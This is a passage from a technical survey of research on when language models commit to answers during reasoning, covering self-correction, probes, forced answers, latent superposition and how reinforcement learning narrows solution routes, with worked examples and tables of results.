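*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared how a model responds to a mistake in the user's message with how it responds to the same mistake in its own unfinished response. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in how often the model reaches the right answer when the mistake appears to be its own. It averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. With a blind spot of that size, a model that recovered from 80% of a user's mistakes would recover from only 28% of the same mistakes in its own text.

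Reasoning models did much better. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B recovered from 91.6% of mistakes in its own solutions to grade-school word problems and from 88.9% of those in the user's message. The 8-billion-parameter version still had a blind spot of 49% on trivial questions, but only 13% on the word problems. Tsui attributes most of the difference to training data. The data typically used to train non-reasoning models contains almost no examples of someone making a mistake and correcting it. Fine-tuning one such model on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%.

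Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. If we treat the blind spot as a rough estimate of s, holding back an answer in our example is worth about 0.19 for the average model without reasoning training, and about 0.02 if "Wait" follows the answer. A model that has learned to write such words gets most of the benefit of holding back even when it answers early.

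These figures come from mistakes that Tsui inserted. Models also left mistakes of their own uncorrected, and they caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these when the same text came from the user. That range is only a lower bound on how often stickiness caused the failure, since a model may lack the knowledge to recognize its own mistake in either place.

### Repeated answers that are not stickiness

A model can return to a wrong answer without having written it down before. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, asked models for a direct answer and then had them solve the same question with a full chain of thought. When the direct answer was wrong, reasoning led to the same wrong answer in 26% to 62% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The same faulty knowledge can produce the same mistake twice, so this is evidence that q is lower than one might hope, rather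 than that s is high. Any measure of stickiness therefore needs a comparison run in which the model can't see the earlier answer.

In the same study, Qwen3-8B showed a preference in the opposite direction. When its intermediate and final answers differed and it had to choose between them, it chose the final one more than 95% of the time, even when only the intermediate answer was correct.

In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), models corrected none of 111 factual errors in their own answers, again mostly because they lacked the relevant facts. The study attributes only one of the errors to commitment. Replacing the mistaken fact removed about half of the errors that followed from it, which shows that later text depends on earlier text. That alone doesn't imply that a model holds on to an answer against better evidence.

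*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after first writing a possible answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of their reflections confirmed the answer they already had. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models may have been sticky, but the first candidate often came after a long derivation, when there was little left to learn. In the formula s(q − p), a small q − p would give the same pattern with any value of s.

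Cutting the reflections short reduced token use by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points. Whether that is a good trade depends on the price of tokens, as in the example above.

Early text also affects recovery when it contains no explicit answer. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, cut each at ten points, and sampled 16 new continuations from each cut. Continuations from early cuts often succeeded, but the success rate dropped sharply after some point and stayed low. The model could still have produced any answer from the later prefixes, but it was less likely to write the correct one. Some decline was to be expected because the study selected failed attempts. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of a written answer from that of a bad line of reasoning.

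*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that a wrong first step usually precedes a wrong final answer. Here too, the link exists partly because hard questions cause both errors.

Text already in the context can change an answer the model has not yet written. In *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a "Yes" or "No" planted in the model's earlier turn shifted its answer to a different question, although the conversation included no request for consistency. Misleading reasoning can also override the answer a model would have given without reasoning. On a task about anachronisms in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), an incorrect chain of thought changed the answer more than half the time for every model tested.

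The experiments suggest that s is substantial for models without reasoning training and much smaller for reasoning models, with large differences between tasks. None of them directly measures how often a current reasoning model keeps an answer it wrote itself when its later reasoning points to a different one, which is the value the worked example needs.

### Keeping hypotheses in text

A model that holds back its answer must keep the alternatives somewhere. The simplest way is to write them down, as in "it is either A or B; check A first". This takes only a few tokens, and the model can reread the list later. Writing them down works only if listing a candidate affects the model less than asserting it.

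In *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), three models solved puzzles with several valid solutions, and their commitment to the solution they eventually gave rose by 11 to 44 percentage points around the first trial assignment they wrote. The trial may not have caused the rise, since a model may first try whatever it already favours. Still, the result suggests that models do not always write a trial neutrally, as one option among several.

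### Keeping hypotheses in hidden states

A model might also hold several hypotheses at once in its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. An ordinary chain of thought reduces the model's probabilities to one token at every step. A continuous chain of thought avoids this. Coconut, the best-known version, feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token.

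*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) makes the theoretical case for this design, using the task of finding out whether one point in a network can be reached from another. A text search follows one route at a time. The paper constructs a model whose continuous thought is a blend, or superposition, of several routes, so each step extends all of them together. It also reports that such blends emerged in training, even though the training examples contained only the best route.

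*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified two-layer model. The model's preference for any one continuation stays bounded during training, so the model gives comparable weight to several plausible routes. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports that another form of continuous reasoning combined multiple chains and shortened the reasoning by a factor of 2.7 to 5.5.

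Other studies find that language models make little use of this possibility. Much of the dispute concerns Soft Thinking, a method that needs no additional training and feeds the model a weighted average of possible tokens instead of one token. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) concluded that models given such averages mostly follow the token with the largest weight.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found much the same with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Replacing an average with its most likely token left the internal representations almost unchanged (a similarity of 0.996, where 1 means identical direction). There was also little to blend, since the weights had a mean entropy of 0.18 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about 1.2 tokens. Where the weights spread out, the alternatives were often punctuation marks or prepositions rather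 than different ideas.

They then tested Coconut on questions that require following a chain of made-up category relations. The table gives its accuracy with and without the continuous thoughts.

| Model | With continuous thoughts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained on text and then fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, pretrained on text and then fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
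| Two-layer model, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |

The pretrained models had learned a shortcut that extracted the answer directly from the question. The model trained from scratch needed its continuous thoughts, which gave weight to both the correct next step and wrong alternatives. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that predicting ordinary text teaches a model to settle on a single token in its last layers. The positive and negative results are therefore compatible, because superposition is possible and small specialised models can learn it, but these tests found no sign of it in models that had first learned from ordinary text.

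A pretrained model could still reason about alternatives in parallel internally while it writes normal text, because the tests only cover thoughts fed back as inputs. A continuous thought would also change the decision process, since the action would be a list of numbers instead of a token. The counts of token strings would then no longer apply.

### Keeping hypotheses in parallel samples

The remaining possibility is to let each response commit early and spread the hypotheses over many responses. A program can sample twenty answers to the same question and return the most common one. Stickiness then matters less, because a response that settles on one answer doesn't affect the others. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) argues on similar grounds for combining several short samples instead of extending one long chain of thought.

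However, differences among the samples help a vote only if the correct answer is the most common one. If a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always return A, whether or not A is correct. Shen and Yao found that when the majority was wrong, the incorrect samples often agreed on one wrong answer.

They express the condition for success as a margin, a − κ(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy on a question and κ is the share of its wrong samples that give the most common wrong answer. More votes help if the margin is positive and hurt if it is negative. With an accuracy of 0.4, the margin is 0.1 if half of the wrong samples give the same answer, but −0.08 if 80% of them do.

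Drawing more samples from the same model doesn't change the margin, so Shen and Yao queried three different models whenever the first model's intermediate and final answers disagreed. On one benchmark of questions that require several facts, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 59% to 66%.

Each sample is a separate episode of the decision process, with its own prefix. The program that collects the votes keeps the alternatives available, and no single response has to keep any option open.

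## Measuring when a model commits to an answer

Delaying an answer can help only while the answer could still change. If a model would give the same answer after 200 tokens of reasoning as after 2,000, the other 1,800 tokens were of no use on that question, unless they included a check that could have failed. Commitment is the point after which the answer the model would give no longer changes. The text alone doesn't reliably show where this point is, because a model can write down an answer and later drop it, or settle on one long before writing it. Researchers use four main procedures to locate the point.

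| Procedure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning at successive points and force an answer | The answer the model gives if it has to stop there | The answer it would reach by continuing |
| Train a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations | Whether the activations contain information about that answer | Whether the model has settled on it |
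| Compare the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers | Which listed answer is ahead, and by how much | Anything not on the list |
| Corrupt the text before or after a point, then force an answer | How much the forced answer depends on that text | Whether the model would have repaired the damage |

### Three commitment points in one response

Even with a single procedure, the measured point of commitment depends on the rule used to interpret the results. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with C, and we cut off its reasoning at each of six points and force an answer.

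| Share of the reasoning kept | Forced answer | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | B | 0.10 |
| 20% | C | 0.40 |
| 40% | B | 0.30 |
| 60% | C | 0.50 |
| 80% | C | 0.90 |
| 100% | C | 0.95 |

The forced answer first matches the final answer at 20%. It stops changing at 60%, which is what we call commitment here. The largest single rise in the probability of C comes at 80%.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses the first match. Across five reasoning models, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after that point. A model can leave an answer and return to it, as in the table, so the share written after it commits in the stricter sense may be smaller.

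### A sharp step partway through

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the largest rise in confidence. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). After each sentence of a response, they cut off the rest, closed the reasoning, added "Therefore, the final answer is" and took the model's most probable answer. They compared it with the model's final answer in the full response, whether or not that was correct.

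In gpt-oss-20b's responses to MATH-500, confidence mostly stayed close to either its level without any reasoning or its level at the end, instead of climbing steadily. The largest rise at a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary.

The boundary's position depended mainly on the model family. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels in every response analysed.

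Before the boundary, many responses went through intermediate guesses, which are answers other than the final one that the model would have given with some confidence (0.69 on average for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500). Responses with such guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. When the model tried the same problem again, it tended to go through the same guesses.

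These figures describe a selected set of responses. Scalena and colleagues dropped every response to a question that the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and every response in which reasoning raised confidence by less than 0.5. The first filter removes many questions on which the model may have been committed from the start. Because of the second, confidence rises by at least 0.5 in every remaining response, though not necessarily in one sentence.

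They estimate confidence from the first token of the answer, which requires a third filter. If the final answer is 49 and its first token is "4", a high probability for "4" could also mean 40 or 420. They discarded responses with such collisions, about 9% on average, but 57% of Gemma 4's 90 responses on AIME 2025, which left about 39 responses for that result.

### Corrupting the text before and after the step

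If the answer is settled at the boundary, corrupting the text after it should affect the answer less than corrupting the text before it. Scalena and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025 by changing some numbers in the reasoning by up to 5 in either direction and then forcing an answer. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the answer stayed the same.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary, later text removed | Changes after the boundary, earlier text intact |
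|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The forced answer depends more on the earlier text, but the two conditions differ in more than the position of the damage. When the changes came after the boundary, the model could still read an intact derivation that was enough to produce the answer, but when they came before it, the model had no other text to rely on and no chance to find the mistake. A fairer test would corrupt the earlier text and then let the model continue.

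Corrupting half of the numbers in the later text changed 28% of the answers, so that text has some influence. Scalena and colleagues describe reasoning after the boundary as epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. That description fits the undamaged responses better than it fits this experiment.

### The answer now and the answer later

Forcing a model to answer is an intervention, and it may produce an answer the model was about to reject. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) show how far a forced answer can differ from the one the model would reach if it continued. At 90 points where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B already had the correct answer to a MATH-500 problem, they inserted a sentence to tell it that it had made an error and that a particular wrong answer was correct.

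When the model was forced to answer immediately after the planted sentence, it was correct in only 32.2% of cases and gave the planted answer in 64.4%. When it was allowed to continue, it reached the correct answer in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% without the planted sentence. Forced answers alone would suggest that the model had switched answers, although it usually recovered when allowed to continue.

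One can avoid forcing by sampling many continuations from each cut and counting how often they end in the same answer. *Many Solutions, One Answer* did this on puzzles with four or six valid solutions, drawing 16 continuations from each of nine cuts. The median share that ended in the original solution first reached 90% at these points:

| Model | Four valid solutions | Six valid solutions |
|---|---|---|
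| Qwen3-1.7B | 40% of the reasoning | 70% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 50% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 80% |

These are later than many of the boundaries found by forcing. The tasks differ, and so does what is being measured, because a model that would answer C if stopped may still switch to another solution if it continues. With only 24 problems per model, the differences between models are uncertain.

Zhou and colleagues used the same idea to test how often a model loses a correct answer by continuing after it has reached one. They drew four new continuations from each of 379 such points. All four kept the correct answer in 348 cases, and average accuracy fell by 3.6 points overall. A few problems caused most of the losses. An ideal rule that used the right answers to stop each response at its best point would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for the 7-billion-parameter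 version. It would also have saved 39% of the tokens.

Accuracy among responses still running often falls as the token limit grows, because easy problems finish early and the remaining responses are increasingly attempts at hard ones. The fall therefore doesn't show that long reasoning makes answers worse. When Zhou and colleagues compared the same responses at successive points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the accuracy of the forced answers rose by a total of 8.5 points for the smaller model and 20.0 for the larger, which suggests that late reasoning often still improves the answer in responses this long.

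### Reading the answer from activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B would eventually choose. An ordinary probe on a single token's activations did little better than chance, so they used one that learns which earlier tokens to weigh most heavily. They compared this probe with forced answers and with a monitor, a second language model that reports whether the text so far has indicated a final answer.

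On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, long before the monitor could identify the answer from the text. But on GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues use a score that compares how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise. A score near 0 means they rise together, and a large score means that information appears in the text after it is already in the activations. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, it produced some of its reasoning after the probe could already predict its answer.

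This emphasis on difficulty seems to conflict with Scalena and colleagues' finding that the model family matters most. Much of the disagreement may arise because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found the earliest commitment on those questions.

Larger models also tend to commit earlier on the same questions. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the answer to an MMLU-Redux question was generally easier to read at the start of the reasoning in larger models, although the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions were similar. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar trend on chemistry questions among three Qwen3 models before any reinforcement learning. Larger models may simply recall some answers that smaller models need several steps to work out.

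### Whether late doubts are genuine

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "but" after they seem to have an answer. The two main studies appear to disagree about what this means. Scalena and colleagues found that these words are about as common after the boundary as before it, and concluded that the late ones resemble deliberation but don't affect the answer. Boppana and colleagues concluded that backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations usually reflect real shifts in the model's belief.

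The second conclusion comes from comparing whole responses. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to MMLU-Redux questions, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% at every step. Steps in these responses were less than half as likely to contain a doubt or change of direction as steps in the other 307.

| Event | Rate per step, high confidence throughout | Rate per step, other responses |
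|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| All three | 0.020 | 0.045 |

*Reasoning Theater* says in its abstract that these events occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts, a stronger claim than the table supports. If both groups of responses had the same average number of steps, about 24% of the events would occur in responses with constant high confidence. The other responses may not all contain large shifts either, because a model's confidence can stay low throughout.

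The events also did not reliably coincide with the shifts. Boppana and colleagues checked whether a doubt occurred within ten steps of a change of 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as frequent after such a change as at other times. This pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the doubts tended to come before the changes. Other window lengths gave different patterns. Backtracking thus suggests that a response is uncertain, but it does not mark when the answer changes.

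With that correction, the two studies are compatible. A model may express more doubts throughout its response to a question that is hard for it, including after its answer has stabilised. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 first leans towards the answer that would be right in Python 2, then switches after noting that the question concerns Python 3. In another, it goes through all four options three times while the probe stays above 90% for the same option.

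By definition, a model has not yet committed to an answer if a later doubt overturns it, so every doubt after commitment leaves the answer in place. This doesn't show that those doubts are empty, because a real check would often leave the answer in place too, just as checking a correct sum normally confirms it. To show that a check is empty, one would have to give the model a wrong answer and see whether the check still confirms it. The planted sentence in Zhou and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test, and the later reasoning there usually restored the correct answer.

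Stopping the reasoning early is a more practical test. Boppana and colleagues ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux once the probe reached 95% confidence, which saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. Scalena and colleagues trained a different probe, which predicts whether the model's current guess is its final one. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first such prediction saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. Some of these losses occur because the probe stops the model before it has committed to an answer, so they do not show how useful the text after commitment is. Still, removing that text without losing accuracy is evidently hard.

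### Measuring commitment over a finite set of answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define commitment without forcing an answer or training a probe. For a yes-or-no question, they list the acceptable wordings of each answer, such as "Verdict: yes". At each prefix they compute the probability that the model would continue with one of those wordings, and take

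δ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

If the wordings for "yes" have a total probability of 0.02 and those for "no" 0.002, δ is about 2.3. "Yes" then has a probability of 0.91 when only these two answers are counted, even though the model will most likely write something else next.

The answer becomes visible at the first token from which a simple program can read it. The commitment time is the earliest position before that token where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of 0.88) and the favoured answer never changes afterwards. The lead is the number of tokens between the commitment time and the token where the answer becomes visible.

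This definition can distinguish between prefixes even when generation is deterministic. Zhang and colleagues generated responses by always choosing the most probable token. Restarting the model from any prefix of such a response under the same rule produces the same ending, because both the choice and the transition are certain. Judged by the ending alone, the final answer would seem fixed from the first token, but the probabilities in δ can still change from one prefix to the next. *Many Solutions, One Answer* avoided this problem differently, by sampling tokens at random.

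In the main experiments, Qwen3-4B-Instruct filled in a short template to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even, or whether one sum was larger than another.

| Task | Mean position of the visible answer | Mean lead |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | token 43 | 17 tokens |
| The same, with a reworded prompt | token 54 | 20 tokens |
| The same, with different answer words | token 41 | 17 tokens |
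| Is the first sum larger? | token 37 | 31 tokens |

On the last task, the model committed to an answer after only five or six tokens on average, too early to have written out both sums. It was right 84% of the time, and it committed early to some of its wrong answers too. So δ tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct.

The leads are partly a product of the template. On the parity task, the model must write a line saying whether the total is even or odd before it gives the verdict, so a human reader can infer the verdict several tokens before the program can determine it. A version with stricter format checks also gave shorter leads. Because the method covers only the listed wordings, it doesn't show how the model would answer if it were free to say something else.

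The same idea applies to more than two options. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) scored every option in multiple-choice questions about images at five points in the reasoning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In 33.8% of the model's errors, the wrong option ranked first by the midpoint and at every later check. In the other two-thirds, the order of the options was still changing in the second half of the reasoning.

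### A decision or just the next word

Han, Kim and Jeon argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026) that a probe may detect the word a model is about to write rather than a decision about the final answer, because just before the model writes a name, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that name.

One test of when a model commits to an answer used correct responses by Qwen3.5-4B on a synthetic reasoning task with several named candidates. A probe identified the answer 18.2% of the time, which is chance, sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

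The next test used the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. A probe trained to predict the next candidate mentioned was right 96.6% of the time, while one trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, where chance was 18.6%. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result.

Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. They used a probe like that of Boppana and colleagues on Qwen3-8B as it answered MMLU questions. The probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer, but by only 23 when predicting the next option the model would mention. It predicted the final answer well above the baseline even before the model had referred to any option. The model, the task and the type of probe all differ from the first experiment, so it is unclear which of them reverses the result.

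The objection applies directly to probes, including the one Scalena and colleagues use for early stopping. It is less damaging to the main finding of *Reasoning Theater*, because forced answers agreed with the probe from the start on easy questions. Han and colleagues' own counterexample comes from a similar setting. Scalena and colleagues located their boundary by forcing answers, which requires no probe.

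Forced answers have a related weakness, however. After the planted sentence in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the forced answer usually repeated the candidate just mentioned, and the model abandoned it when allowed to continue. The finite-answer method doesn't need a probe either, but within a few tokens of the verdict it also measures an answer that is about to be written. It provides much evidence of an earlier preference only when it detects the answer well before the verdict. Sampling complete continuations is the least vulnerable to this problem because it counts the answers the model ends with.

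Other experiments confirm that information in a model's activations need not determine the outcome. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied internal states from a chain of thought into a prompt that asked for an immediate answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, 17% of the states made the model answer correctly, and some of these states came from chains that ended in a wrong answer. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, could read the carried digits of an addition from a model's activations. But replacing those activations with ones from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the expected sum in 64 test pairs.

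### Gradual commitment in an agent

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Each step was a separate prompt and response, in which the model saw the whole grid, reasoned in text and chose one of four directions. The researchers forced a choice at 98,310 points across 1,276 decisions, and counted the model as committed once its preferred direction stopped changing.

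The model committed to a choice at a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning, which is within the range that Scalena and colleagues found for the same model on other tasks. It settled on that choice gradually. It switched its preferred direction 6.0 times on average before committing, and the mean probability of its eventual choice rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The pattern was almost the same at points before the text first named a direction as a choice, so the model was not just repeating what it had written.

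Whether confidence appears to jump or rise gradually depends partly on how it is measured. If every response jumps once, but at a different time, the average over many responses will rise smoothly. But averaging can't produce six switches in a single response. Switches can come from tiny changes when several directions have nearly equal probabilities, and a rule based on the largest rise in confidence ignores these small changes. The task may also matter, since several directions can be equally good in a grid.

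A choice that the model has committed to in this sense can still be easy to change. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the second most probable direction was correct. When the eventual choice had a probability below 0.7, the forced choice always switched to the suggested direction. When that probability was 0.95 or higher, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the forced choice in only 9.6% of cases. Because these were forced choices, some of the switches might have disappeared if the model had continued.

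### What early and late commitment imply

The evidence that models commit early is strong for easy questions and for some model families. Forced answers and probes have different weaknesses, but both show early commitment on the recall questions of MMLU-Redux. On harder questions, the answer often stays open for at least half of the reasoning. In both cases, a model that has committed to an answer can still write a different one, but is unlikely to.

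A model can commit to an answer late without having considered any alternatives, so late commitment alone does not show that it was keeping its options open. Suppose a model adds 2,467 and 7,533 from right to left. The total is 10,000, but if the second number were 7,532, the total would be 9,999. Every digit depends on the last column, and the leading digits are unknown until the carries reach them. If the model were forced to answer at different points along the way, its answers would probably keep changing until near the end, simply because the calculation was unfinished.

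A model can also commit late because its answer keeps changing. If it is confident in A, then in B and finally in C, it commits late even though it never held more than one answer at a time. This explains the intermediate guesses in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* at least as well as a deliberate effort to keep several answers open does. The timing of the last change does not distinguish the two cases.

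Showing that a model delays its answer to keep its options open requires evidence that the alternatives were still possible and that the model delayed because further reasoning could decide between them. A model that delays for this reason should write less when nothing is left to decide. DeepSeek-R1 often did not do this on MMLU-Redux. In some responses, it kept comparing the options even though the probe had favoured the same one with at least 90% confidence from the first step.

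## Measuring what reinforcement learning does to the range of routes

A model can commit to its answer late in every response and still take the same route each time. Checking whether training keeps several routes in use therefore requires comparing many responses to the same problem at different stages of training. The training objective determines how an ideal model would divide its attempts among the routes, which gives a baseline for the comparison.

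### What a prefix is worth to a model that samples

An optimal policy can finish correctly from any prefix that can still be extended to a correct equation. A real model samples each token from its own probabilities, so it may fail from the same prefix. The value of a prefix for that model is the probability that it finishes correctly from there. If 30% of its responses that begin with "9 −" end correctly, that opening has a value of 0.3, however many correct equations remain reachable.

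Training tries to raise the success rate, often with a penalty for leaving the reference model. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, which is the average, over the model's responses, of the logarithm of the model's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, give the standard solution. The best policy assigns a complete string y the probability

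π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, r(y) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a prefix is the sum over all the strings that begin with it, so

π\*(prefix) = π_ref(prefix) × (reference average of exp(r/β) over continuations) / Z.

The token-level equations of Rafailov and colleagues lead to the same result. In them, each prefix s has a value V\*(s). If the reward comes only at the end, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by exp((V\*(next prefix) − V\*(s))/β). When we multiply these factors along a prefix, all the values except the first and last cancel. The token probabilities after each prefix must add up to 1, so exp(V\*(s)/β) equals the average of exp(V\*(next prefix)/β) over the next token, weighted by the reference probabilities. A finished string's value is its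 reward, so working back from the finished strings gives the average in the formula.

Suppose the reference model starts half its responses with opening A and half with opening B, and succeeds 90% of the time after A and 30% after B. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, a correct response has weight exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and an incorrect one has weight 1. The average weight is 0.9 × 7.39 + 0.1 = 6.75 after A and 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 = 2.92 after B, so A's share is 6.75/9.67, or about 0.70.

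| Penalty β | Share of A | Share of B | Success after B | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 54% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 76% | 92% |
| Approaching 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |

As β approaches 0, the probability of an incorrect response approaches 0, but the correct responses keep their original proportions, so B never disappears. In the reference model, 45% of responses were correct and began with A, and 15% were correct and began with B, which gives the ratio of three to one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves more generally that, with such a penalty, the optimum gives every action some probability if the reference model does.

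This formula counts the continuations that are good under one reward, weighting each by how likely the reference model is to write it. POWER averages over many rewards, so it would be the same after A and B if all responses had equal length.

With partial credit, the formula includes a kind of option value. Suppose opening C always leads to a score of 0.5, while D leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 0.5, but at β = 0.5 their average weights are 2.72 and 4.19. If the reference model used both equally, D would get 61% of the responses, because after D the policy can still shift its later tokens towards the continuations that score 1. With rewards of only 1 and 0, two openings with the same reference success rate always have the same weight, however varied their continuations are.

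### Why training can narrow more than its objective requires

Without the penalty, the objective is the total probability of a correct response. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that every policy that always succeeds then has the same maximal value. One such policy might write a single solution every time, and another might use all correct solutions equally. The objective therefore favors neither keeping a route open nor closing it.

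They attribute the narrowing to how training samples solutions. A correct solution with probability 0.6 appears in the training batch twice as often as one with probability 0.3, so it gets about twice as much reinforcement. In their model of GRPO, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities therefore grows at every update, and it grows faster as the gap widens. Eventually the rarer solution stops appearing. With 16 samples per problem, a solution with probability 0.01 appears in about 15% of batches, and one with probability 0.001 in fewer than 2%. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, one came to dominate even when all three started with equal probability, and chance determined which.

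Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, identify a second cause, which operates even when the more common solution has no advantage. They show that an ideal update multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses by the same factor, which preserves their proportions. Real updates use small random samples, so the proportions drift. If two routes start at 50% each and noise moves them to 60% and 40%, with either route equally likely to gain, each route's probability still averages 50%. But the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats whichever route gains. Under the paper's stated conditions, repeated noise of this kind lowers the expected entropy even when every response gets the same reward.

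The penalty counteracts both effects. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that output diversity kept declining without the penalty, and that adding it preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy. A very small penalty may not be enough. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network usually can't represent the ideal optimum exactly. If it can't, and β is small, even a slight gain in accuracy outweighs closeness to the reference model, so training favours narrow policies. A perfect optimiser would therefore reach the 75-to-25 split in the example, but real training can end far from it.

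### Access and execution in Countdown

Zhou and Li provide the most detailed measurement of lost routes. They group the solutions of each Countdown puzzle by the first number and operator, such as "4 ×", and call each group an entrance family. The probability of solving a puzzle through a family is the probability that the model starts that way (access) multiplied by the probability that it then finishes correctly (execution).

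The study used two training runs. The first was its own PPO training of Qwen2.5-3B, with no penalty for moving away from the reference model and only one response per puzzle at each step. The second was GRPO training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, available as a public series of checkpoints (saved versions of a model). The study tested checkpoints from the first run on 150 new puzzles and checkpoints from the second on 135, with 320 responses per puzzle. In the table, accuracy is the success rate of a single response, and pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 responses succeeds.

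| Checkpoint | Accuracy | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 25 | 0.5% | 41.6% | 0.189 |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 75 | 12.9% | 54.3% | 0.283 |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 0.268 |

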